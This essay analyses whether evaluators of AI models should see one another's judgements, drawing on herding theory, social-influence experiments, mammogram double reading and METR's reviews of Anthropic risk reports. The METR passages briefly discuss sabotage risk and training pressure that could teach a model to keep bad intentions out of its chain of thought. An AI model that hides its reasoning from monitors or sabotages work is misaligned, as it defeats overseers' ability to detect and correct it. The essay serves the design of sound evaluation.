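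The seller does better with the queue here, but someone who wanted to know what the object was worth would do better with the auction, because the exits reveal all five signals and the queue reveals only two. Neeman and Orosel say that approaching buyers in turn also aggregates information better, which fits their equilibrium without herding but not this example.

Evaluators don't have a buyer's reason to hold back, but they could stay silent in the same way if each were asked only whether it wanted to change the published figure.

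### A smaller winner's curse and a worse average

Copying also changes the winner's curse. Suppose five evaluators have independent private errors with σ = 1 and no shared error. Evaluator 1 publishes its estimate. The other four see it, but not one another's, and each reports the average of Evaluator 1's estimate and its own. Equal weighting is correct for two equally reliable estimates, so none of the four is making a mistake.

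Evaluator i's report has an error of (e₁ + e_i)/2. The same expression works for evaluator 1, whose error is (e₁ + e₁)/2. The lowest of the five reports therefore has an error of

(e₁ + e_min)/2

where e_min is the lowest of the five private errors. Since e₁ averages zero and e_min averages −1.163, the lowest report is too low by 0.581 on average, half as much as with sealed reports. Its mean squared error is

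¼(1 + 1.80 + 2 × 0.20) = 0.80

where 1 is the average of e₁², 1.80 is the average of e_min², and 0.20 is the average of their product. With sealed reports it is 1.80.

The average of the five reports becomes less accurate. Evaluator 1's error now has a weight of 0.6 and each of the other four errors has a weight of 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, compared with 0.20 when the reports are sealed.

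| | Sealed | Half weight on the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the lowest report | −1.163 | −0.581 |
| Mean squared error of the lowest report | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error of the average | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mean squared error of the median | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Model ten times over the line released, if one approval is enough | 58% | 25% |
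| Model ten times over the line released, if the average decides | 1.3% | 5.7% |

*Five evaluators, independent private errors of a factor of ten, no shared error.*

Whether this copying makes a decision safer depends on how the official uses the reports. An official who acts on the most lenient report makes fewer dangerous mistakes when the other evaluators have seen the first report, but one who averages the reports makes more than four times as many.

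Even the gain under the lenient rule comes entirely from the smaller bias, which an official who knew σ could have corrected without open reports. Once she adds back the expected error, the lowest sealed report has a mean squared error of 0.45 and the lowest open one 0.46. Open reports also look more trustworthy than sealed ones because they are half as far apart, even though their average is less accurate.

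A reader who knows that each later evaluator gave half weight to the first report can recover the private estimates by doubling each later report and subtracting the first. But real evaluators seldom say how much an earlier report influenced them, and may not know.

### Counting the first report again and again

The four evaluators in that example see only one earlier report. In a longer queue, each evaluator also has to work out how much of each earlier report comes from the ones before it. Eyster and Rabin study people who understand that others have evidence, but treat each earlier judgement as if it reflected only that person's own evidence.

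In Eyster and Rabin's model, the truth is one of two possibilities, and everyone reports an exact probability. Correct reasoning adds up everyone's evidence, measured in log odds, with equal weights. A naive third person counts the first person's evidence twice, once from the first report and once from the second. A naive fourth person counts it four times. In the fifth report, the weights on the five pieces of evidence are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1.

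When reports are fine-grained and evidence can be of any strength, people who reason correctly almost surely end up at the truth. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive people became practically certain of the wrong answer about 11 percent of the time. By the tenth report, 11.2 percent of them gave the truth a probability of 5 percent or less, compared with 0.2 percent of people who reasoned correctly. If large errors are penalized heavily enough, naive people do worse on average than someone who always answers 50 percent. *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) repaired a gap in the proof that naive people always end up certain, and the result stands.

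The same mistake affects hazard estimates less, because evaluators average them instead of adding them up. Suppose each evaluator reports the plain average of its own estimate and all the earlier reports. The first estimate then has half the weight in every later report. With five evaluators, the last report has a mean squared error of 0.33σ², compared with 0.20σ² for the average of five independent estimates. Adding more evaluators never brings the error below 0.29σ², so the last report is only about as accurate as the average of three or four independent estimates, even in a very long queue.

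People in experiments follow their own evidence more than is best for them, according to a meta-study cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026). Herding may still be a worry, as Eyster and Rabin argue that the balance between early and late evidence matters more in the long run than the balance between one's own evidence and everyone else's.

### Evaluators who want to look right

So far we have assumed that everyone tries to be accurate. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments to protect their reputations. In the model, managers don't know whether they are able, and the labour market judges them by their decisions and by how their investments turn out.

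Scharfstein and Stein thought such herding required able managers to make similar errors, so that two managers who disagreed would both look less able. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that managers also herd when their errors are independent. A manager who wants to look right makes the call that is more likely to prove correct, even if the people relying on her would rather know what she found.

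Suppose most people think a model has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and evaluators' tests are right 70 percent of the time. Evaluator A says "safe", which raises the chance to 78 percent. Evaluator B's tests point to danger, which brings the chance back to 60 percent. "Safe" is still the better bet for B's reputation, so B says "safe". An official who holds back any model with more than a 30 percent chance of being dangerous hears "safe" twice and lets this one through. She would have stopped it if she had known B's result, because the chance of danger was 40 percent.

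In a sealed report, B would have said "dangerous", because its own result outweighs the starting odds. But sealing doesn't help if the evaluators already lean strongly one way. If everyone starts out 80 percent sure that the model is safe, B's tests lower B's confidence only to 63 percent, so B says "safe" without having seen anyone else's report.

In these models, the market learns how managers' investments turned out, but evaluators of rare catastrophes get almost no such feedback. If people instead judge evaluators by how well they agree with one another, copying becomes more attractive.

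Rewarding originality might reduce herding. Banerjee finds that people follow their own evidence for longer if the first person to find the right answer gets a larger prize, although a small bonus may change nothing. An evaluator credited with being the first to find a danger would have more reason to report a result that contradicted the others.

### How easily a herd breaks

The usual reply to worries about cascades is that they are fragile, because every evaluator knows that a long run of "safe" verdicts may rest on only two evaluators' tests. Suppose someone publishes a test result that points to danger and is as reliable as one evaluator's evidence. The chance that the model is safe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If the next evaluator's own tests also point to danger, it falls to 36 percent, and that evaluator says "dangerous". Evaluators are then using their own evidence again, no matter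 how many had copied earlier verdicts.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate how much public news helps when each person's evidence is 75 percent reliable. Without it, people in the queue settle on the right answer 81 percent of the time. With an average of one public result per 1,000 people, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 86 percent of the time. With an average of ten, this rises to 98 percent.

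Public news helps everyone once a cascade has started, but can do harm if it comes before the first report. If this early news is slightly more reliable than any one evaluator's tests, everyone follows it and nobody reveals their own evidence. Banerjee and Bikhchandani et al. both suggest that a group may do better if the first few people choose without seeing one another's choices.

A herd's fragility also depends on its members knowing how little evidence they are following. Eyster and Rabin show that if two answers start out equally likely, people who reason correctly can be 99 percent sure of the wrong one no more than about 1 percent of the time. When such people are often wrong as a group, they are also unsure, so a little new evidence can change their minds. Naive evaluators become more certain with every report that repeats the first one, so a single contrary test may not persuade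 them.

Even a fragile herd takes time to break, and it may not break before an AI model is released. Ten public results per 1,000 people is one for every hundred verdicts, while a model may have only a handful of evaluators by then.

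## Measured effects of showing people one another's estimates

When people see one another's estimates, the estimates usually move closer together but don't necessarily become more accurate. Experimenters therefore measure the spread of the estimates separately from their error, mostly using questions with known answers.

### Answers that converge

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. In sessions of twelve, the students sat alone at computers and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw either the group's average, everyone's answers so far, or nothing. Only answers within 40 percent of the truth earned money, and closer ones earned more, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

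Students who didn't see others' answers hardly changed their own as a group. When students could see others' answers, the spread of answers narrowed sharply, but the error of the group's average didn't change significantly. They also became more confident than students who couldn't see others' answers.

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence had undermined the group. But an identity in the same paper shows that someone must have benefited. If x̄ is the average of n estimates and h is the truth, then

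(x̄ − h)² + (1/n) Σ(x_i − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(x_i − h)².

The first term is the group's error, the second is the spread, and the right-hand side is the individuals' average error. If the spread falls while the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average.

Suppose three evaluators put a model's risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the true risk is 1 in 100. On a base-10 log scale, their errors are 0, −1 and −2. Their average squared error is 1.67, which is the squared error of the group's mean estimate (1) plus the variance of the estimates (0.67). If they compare notes and all settle on 1 in 1,000, the average squared error falls to 1, but the group's squared error is still 1, and an official who reads the reports no longer learns that one evaluator thought the risk was 1 in 100.

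Lorenz and colleagues measured this last effect by scoring how centrally the truth lay among the twelve answers. The score was 6 if half the answers were on each side of the truth and 0 if the truth was outside their range. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point.

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), a reply to the Zurich experiment, called its result surprising because earlier research had found that feedback containing statistics or arguments made estimates more accurate. Later analyses found that the individuals did improve. Whether the experiment counts against disclosure therefore depends on how the official uses the reports. An official who reads only one report is better off if its author has seen the others, but one who averages all twelve gains little or nothing from disclosure.

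The students also shared an error. On the log scale, their average first answer was too low on all six questions, by 12 to 55 percent. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in such a crowd typically move toward the more common answers and end up clustered more tightly around the wrong value.

Lorenz and colleagues discarded four answers that students had apparently entered for fun, to see how far an absurd number would move the displayed average or stretch the graph.

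### Who revises, and whom they follow

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a much larger experiment, written up with Devon Brackbill, in which the group's average did improve. The 1,360 participants, recruited online, worked in groups of 40 and estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of candies in a jar. Each participant gave a first answer, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own.

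In some groups, everyone had the same number of connections. In others, one randomly chosen person, the hub, had far more than anyone else. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

| Group | Spread of answers | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal connections | −43% | −10% | −12% |
| Hub whose answer pulled toward the truth | −42% (all hubs) | −43% | −48% |
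| Hub whose answer pulled away from the truth | −42% (all hubs) | +19% | +32% |
| No information about others | −3% | no significant change | no significant change |

*Change from the first answer to the third, in Becker's experiment.*

With equal connections, the average individual's error also fell by 23 percent, compared with 3 percent in the control group.

The spread narrowed by almost the same amount with and without a hub, so it says nothing about whether a group has become more accurate. To explain the changes in accuracy, Becker uses a model in which each person's new answer is a weighted average:

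new answer = α × own answer + (1 − α) × average answer of connections

Suppose one evaluator is exactly right and another is too high by a factor of ten, so their errors are 0 and 1 on the log scale. If each moves 30 percent of the way toward the other, the errors become 0.3 and 0.7. The average error stays at 0.5, and only the spread shrinks. But if the accurate evaluator moves 10 percent of the way and the inaccurate one moves 50 percent, the errors become 0.1 and 0.5, and the average falls to 0.3.

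Becker's participants behaved more like the second pair. People with larger initial errors revised more (a correlation of 0.41). The correlation held, though it fell to 0.25, after Becker accounted for inaccurate people's tendency to start further from their neighbours. The groups where this pattern was strongest improved the most.

In groups with a hub, the others moved their estimates toward the hub's. Averaged over all these groups, neither the mean nor the median reliably improved, because a random person's answer is as likely to mislead as to help. But a hub can help a group even when the hub's own estimate is less accurate than the group's average. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a hub who says 120 is further from the truth but still pulls the average up toward it.

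If the other evaluators of an AI model read the developer's own safety report and little else, the developer is a hub, and their estimates will tend to move toward the developer's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right.

Becker thinks Lorenz and colleagues missed an improvement because their experiment was too small, and supports this with simulations based on their data. That is plausible, since a 10 percent reduction in error would be hard to detect with 24 group answers per condition. An improvement of that size is also modest compared with the loss of spread.

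The distribution of the first answers also matters. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those of Lorenz and Becker. Groups with evenly shared influence ended up more accurate when the first answers roughly followed a normal distribution. Groups with concentrated influence did better when a few answers were far higher than the rest, because those answers can dominate a plain average, while a leader chosen at random is unlikely to have given one of them.

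Hazard estimates can fall into either category, depending on the scale. If private errors are normal on the base-10 log scale with σ = 1, and the risk is small enough that nobody's estimate approaches certainty, the plain average of the probabilities is expected to be about 14 times too high. An official can remove this bias by averaging the logarithms instead, without anyone having to follow a leader.

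Most of the benefit to individuals may come from the first look at others' answers. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second.

### Votes cast in turn

Participants in these experiments all answered alone before they saw other people's estimates. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), by Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt, tested groups without that first step. According to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two options each, such as which of two shapes has the larger area. They voted one after another, and in one condition they could see how many earlier voters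 had chosen each answer.

On 25 of the questions, most people who voted alone were right. Eight sessions gave 200 group results on these questions with hidden votes and 200 with visible votes. The counts in Frey and van de Rijt's *Appendix to “Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd”* add up to 179 correct majorities when votes were hidden and 160 when they were visible, so groups with visible votes failed to reach a correct majority about twice as often (40 times, compared with 21).

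Individual voters nevertheless became more accurate, because following a majority that is usually right works better than trusting a weak hunch. The majorities did worse because early mistakes spread, as cascade theory predicts.

A second experiment, run online, used groups of up to 100. Later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but not on difficult ones, even after 100 votes. People also followed the running count more as votes accumulated. When the share of earlier voters who were right was 20 percentage points higher, the next person's odds of being right were about 1.6 times as high among the first fifty voters and 2.1 times as high among the last fifty.

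The result was different on questions that most people got wrong when they voted alone. On these, the majority of a 100-person group was right 9 percent of the time with hidden votes and 30 percent of the time with visible votes. A large group of independent voters who share a misconception will almost always reach the wrong answer, but a group that copies its first few members will occasionally copy someone who is right. The laboratory groups showed a similar but less certain improvement, and the online groups of 15 showed none. Frey and van de Rijt had designed the experiments for the easier questions, so there were few difficult ones.

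Evaluators who all use the same inadequate test face a similar problem. A sealed majority vote would repeat their shared error, though an open vote would sometimes avoid it by luck. A better test would correct the error more reliably than open voting.

### Scientists who see other reviewers' scores

Experts who judge separately can disagree a great deal. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two independently staffed committees, and Arbuzov reports that about half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

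*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, studied whether reviewers respond to one another's scores. Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019) quotes a summary of the design. Faculty members at seven US medical schools, 277 in all, scored 47 early-stage research proposals. They then saw scores attributed to anonymous reviewers from their own discipline or another one, and could revise their own scores. The experimenters had invented the scores they showed, so these gave reviewers no information about the proposals.

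Some reviewers were easier to influence than others. According to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, women were 13.9 percent more likely than men to revise their scores, and women in male-dominated fields were especially likely to. Very highly cited reviewers revised 24 percent less often than the rest. In Becker's experiment, people who revised less had more influence on the group, and the group benefited because they were also more accurate. If highly cited reviewers revise less for some other reason, such as status, the group will not benefit from their extra influence.

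For estimates of danger, it also matters whether critical judgements have more influence than favourable ones. *Negativity Bias* (Roberto, 2022) describes experiments in two grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 projects, in which Jacqueline Lane and colleagues varied whether the scores a reviewer saw were higher or lower than the reviewer's own. Lower scores had more influence, and Lane and colleagues warn that sharing scores can make funding decisions more conservative.

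A simple calculation shows what this would do to hazard estimates. Suppose two evaluators with independent private errors exchange their estimates and both revise. The more lenient one moves a fraction a of the way toward the other, and the more severe one moves a fraction c. The gap between them averages 1.128σ, so the lower report is now too low by

0.564σ − 1.128σ·a

on average, and the mean of the two reports is too high by 0.564σ(a − c). If a is 30 percent, c is 10 percent and σ is a factor of ten, the lower report is about 1.7 times too low, compared with 3.7 times before the exchange. The average, which had been right, is about 1.3 times too high. An official who acts on the most lenient report gains from this asymmetry, and one who averages the reports ends up somewhat too cautious.

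These percentages are only illustrative, since grant reviewers and AI evaluators may weigh bad news differently. Nobody knows the true quality of a research proposal, so the experiments show who changed their minds but not whether the final scores were better. Boudreau's (2026) review of randomised experiments in live peer review, *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, describes causal research on scientific evaluation as limited.

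### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast cancer screening is closer to risk evaluation than peer review is, because both involve looking for a rare danger. Its decisions are also easier to check than those of peer review, because later tests and diagnoses show which women had cancer. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides. Some centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, and others hide it.

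*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. Among women attending their first screening, seeing that the first reader had recalled a woman made the second reader more likely to recall her too, at 74.7 percent compared with 69.8 percent when the decision was hidden. Seeing that the first reader had not recalled her apparently had no influence, as the second reader recalled her about 2.3 percent of the time either way.

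Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which Klompenhouwer and colleagues found a much larger difference in how many cancers the readers caught.

| | England, visible | England, hidden | Netherlands, visible | Netherlands, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Cancers that screening caught | 82.6% | 82.4% | 75.5% | 83.1% |

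*Outcomes when the second reader could or could not see the first reader's decision.*

Hiding the first reader's decision from the second reduced recalls in England and increased them in the Netherlands. The two programmes had different selection rules. In England, when the second reader copies a recall, a case that would have been disputed becomes an agreed one, and most centres do not check agreed recalls again. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6 percent of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0 percent if it was visible. Roughly 300 more women in every 100,000 therefore went without the extra check when the second reader could see the decision.

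In the Dutch study, a patient was recalled if either reader chose recall. A second reader who copied the first could therefore change the outcome only by copying an all-clear, which could leave a cancer undetected. The recall rate was lower when second readers could see the first reader's decision. If first readers behaved the same way in both conditions, second readers must have been following all-clears. This is the opposite of the English pattern and makes it harder to assume that alarming judgements always have more influence.

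Klompenhouwer and colleagues later asked third readers to settle the Dutch disagreements retrospectively. With those disagreements settled, hidden decisions led to slightly fewer recalls than visible ones (2.2 percent versus 2.3) and more detected cancers (6.8 per 1,000 women versus 6.3). This made the Dutch results look more like the English ones.

The English comparison was not randomised, so the centres may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their decisions (5.1 percent, compared with 5.4), although they had no earlier decision to copy. Perhaps the centres that hid decisions had better readers or different patients, or perhaps first readers judge differently when they know a colleague will see their decision. Lorenz and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect in Zurich, where students' first answers were less spread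 out if they knew that others would see them. So a first report may not be fully independent, even if its author has seen no other reports.

An independent second reading also produces false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings in which the second reader could not see the first decision. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. Officials who decide how many evaluators may block an AI model must likewise weigh missed dangers against false alarms.

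### Bids that attract more bids

Buyers on eBay could see that others had bid on an item but often overlooked why. *When Rational Sellers Face Nonrational Buyers* (Simonsohn and Ariely, 2008) analysed 8,333 auctions of popular DVDs from October 2002. The search results showed each auction's current price and number of bids, but buyers had to click on the item to see its starting price.

Auctions that start low collect more bids on the way up. DVD auctions that started at $1 had an average of 8.8 bids by the time they reached $10, compared with 2.7 for those that started at $9. The extra bids reflected only the lower starting price, but buyers seem to have taken them as a sign of quality. Among auctions that stood at $10, 83 percent of those that had started at $1 attracted another bid, compared with 60 percent of those that had started at $10.

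Buyers did worse when they followed other bidders. A $10 bid had a 16 percent chance of winning an auction that started at $1 and a 40 percent chance of winning one that started at $10. Among winners who bid the same amount, those in the $1 auctions also paid about 3 percent more. Experienced bidders were less likely to bid on auctions with low starting prices, which suggests that people learn to avoid the mistake.

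Sellers could take advantage of this by starting low, at the risk of selling at a loss if few people bid. About 22 percent of the auctions started at $1 or less, although only 0.2 percent ended there. On average, sellers earned almost the same from a $1 start ($9.26) as from a $10 start ($9.27).

A list of evaluators who have cleared an AI model can mislead in the same way. If several of them ran only a short, easy test, the number of approvals is weak evidence that the model is safe. A company could also collect such approvals early, hoping that later evaluators would follow. Readers of the list need to know what each evaluator tested.

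### Language models as judges

Companies and researchers also use language models to judge other models' outputs. Conformity is easy to measure in these judges because an experimenter can give one the same item twice, with and without another judge's verdict, and its first answer won't affect its second. To learn whether seeing the other verdict helps, the experimenter has to count both the right verdicts that become wrong and the wrong ones that become right, since either could increase agreement.

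Seeing one another's estimates helps language models less than it would help independent judges. At the error correlation Kohli found among nine models, averaging two models' estimates would remove about 30 percent of the mean squared error, compared with half if their errors were independent.

Even so, Arbuzov cites evidence that a panel of models from different families agrees with human raters better than one strong model does.

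## What outside evaluators of frontier models see of one another's work

When the nonprofit METR judges how dangerous an AI model is, it has usually read the developer's own conclusion first. Since 2025 it has reviewed a series of risk reports in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that the danger from its models is no greater than a certain level. METR asks for more evidence and says publicly whether it agrees. It is like a second radiologist who can see the first one's decision, except that Anthropic, unlike the first radiologist, built what it is judging and wants to use it.

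### What METR had read in 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns the risk, which Anthropic considered very low, that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. After some METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts of Anthropic's report, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft on August 20, 2025, including the passages it planned to redact. Soon afterwards, Anthropic also shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

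METR added one sealed step. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. METR had done only one such interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single employee may not know about everything on the list.

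The exchange also corrected a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer and sealed its judgement, both organisations would have relied on the same error. But METR could have asked its question without knowing how low Anthropic thought the risk was, because it needed only Anthropic's first answer.

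### From 23 issues to 12

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues. Some of these 12 are new, so the published version omits at least 12 of the original 23.

METR may drop an issue because Anthropic fixed a weak argument or supplied missing evidence, which improves the report, or because METR had misunderstood something, which improves the review. It may also drop an issue through herding, if its staff have grown used to an argument after two months of discussing it with the Anthropic staff who wrote it, and stop objecting although nothing has changed. METR writes that the published report addressed many of its earlier issues, and the correction about training pressure is a clear example of a real improvement. But METR doesn't give a reason for each issue it dropped, so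 readers can't tell from the lower count how many were dropped through herding.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing. That is reassuring about censorship, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic had persuaded METR, because any persuasion would have happened in the preceding two months.

In 2026 METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, with an appendix on how the reviews differ. METR recommends that readers use the review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it. Readers can now compare what METR thought before and after Anthropic revised its report, though they still can't see what METR would have thought without reading Anthropic's conclusion.

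### When METR still disagreed

METR's reviews from May and November 2026 show that an evaluator can see a company's view first and still reject part of it.

The May review assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The updated version,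 METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, repeats that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

By November, METR had much more access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research.

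*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

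The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. A statement that the speedup is "not yet" two leaves all this out, as any coarse verdict would. An outside evaluator who saw only the public report would also have seen a firmer judgement than Anthropic held in private.

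### How much agreement is worth

In all four of these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, though it disagreed about evidence and about a threshold. How reassuring that agreement is depends on how METR reached it.

Suppose a company estimates that its model's risk is ten times below an agreed limit, and a reviewer has independent evidence of the same quality. Each estimate has a normally distributed error on the log10 scale, with a standard deviation of 1 (a factor of ten). The true risk is either ten times below the limit or ten times above it. A sealed reviewer, who has not read the company's report, agrees that the risk is below the limit if its own estimate is below the limit. A reviewer who has read the report averages the two estimates on the log scale, so it agrees unless its own estimate is more than ten times above the limit.

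| | Agrees, if the risk is ten times below the limit | Agrees, if it is ten times above |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed reviewer | 84% | 16% |
| Reviewer who averages in the company's estimate | 98% | 50% |

*The company's estimate is ten times below the limit in every case.*

If the sealed reviewer agrees, the odds that the model is under the limit rise by a factor of 5.3, compared with only about 2 if the reviewer who read the company's report agrees. If the sealed reviewer disagrees, the odds that the model is over the limit rise by a factor of 5.3. If the other reviewer disagrees, having already given the company's estimate half the weight, those odds rise by a factor of 22.

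By this reasoning, METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than a sealed reviewer's would be, and its objections are stronger evidence. Both effects are larger if reviewers give the company's estimate too much weight, and smaller if they judge mainly by their own evidence or look for objections in order to appear independent.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Evaluators can learn more from one another's evidence than from one another's conclusions. However, under the terms of METR's largest study of Anthropic, outsiders could see the conclusions but not most of the evidence.

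From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa quotes METR's remark that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

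Another evaluator that reads this assessment is in much the same position as the third person in a cascade. It learns what METR concluded, but it can't examine the most important evidence, check it for mistakes or work out how much of it overlaps with its own. It can only defer to METR's conclusion or ignore it. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so other evaluators at least know what to ask Anthropic for.

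In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress. He thinks that was sensible, but he was surprised that they needed the assessment to change their minds, because people inside the companies had been saying the same thing for some time.

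The assessment team didn't fully agree. Most of them thought the pace had about doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. The official review called this only plausible. She may have read the policy differently or thought the evidence was stronger. An official who read only the review wouldn't know that someone at METR would have put it more firmly.

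### Rules for evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside them, with access like an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, signed by more than 100 people, that sets conditions for such arrangements. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five:

- Evaluators should be independent, control what they write, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
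- Each company should take in several evaluation organisations, and let them share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of its employees.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect a few critical interests, and only within a time limit.
- Companies shouldn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident that such findings won't cost them their funding.
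- Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff.

The second condition comes closest to addressing the choice between sealed and open reports. It would stop a company from presenting several evaluators as unanimous when they aren't, and make it harder for it to show officials only the most favourable report, as in models of ratings shopping. But the letter doesn't call for evaluators to record a judgement before they see anyone else's. Evaluators could read one another's drafts, settle their differences and still meet all five conditions, with no disagreement left to publish.

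The fifth condition makes this more likely, because an evaluator with a senior employee's access will probably come across the company's own risk estimate early, even without looking for it.

The letter gives the AEF-1 standard as one example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms. It lists the evaluators Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters and says that far more work is needed. METR gives its *Frontier Risk Report* as an example, and the steps it lists for that project begin with the companies' private information, not with an estimate by METR.

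On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate the company from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there were still no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. A rule about when to record a judgement would be a reporting standard, so by Anthropic's account no such rule had been agreed in September.

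A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture are also evaluating the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish.

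Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. If they do, each will make fewer mistakes through ignorance. But they will all have learned about the models from the same documents and staff, so they are more likely to share the mistakes that remain.

METR's terms have varied a good deal from one piece of work to the next.

| Published | Work by METR | What METR drew on | What companies could do to the text |
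|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review of the pilot sabotage report | Full draft, draft internal review, answers from staff | Review it before publication; Anthropic changed nothing |
| May 2026 | *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies | Internal models and private information | Redact their own information or withdraw, but not block the report |
| September 2026 | Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests | Edit it; METR signed off on the result |
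| October 2026 | Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
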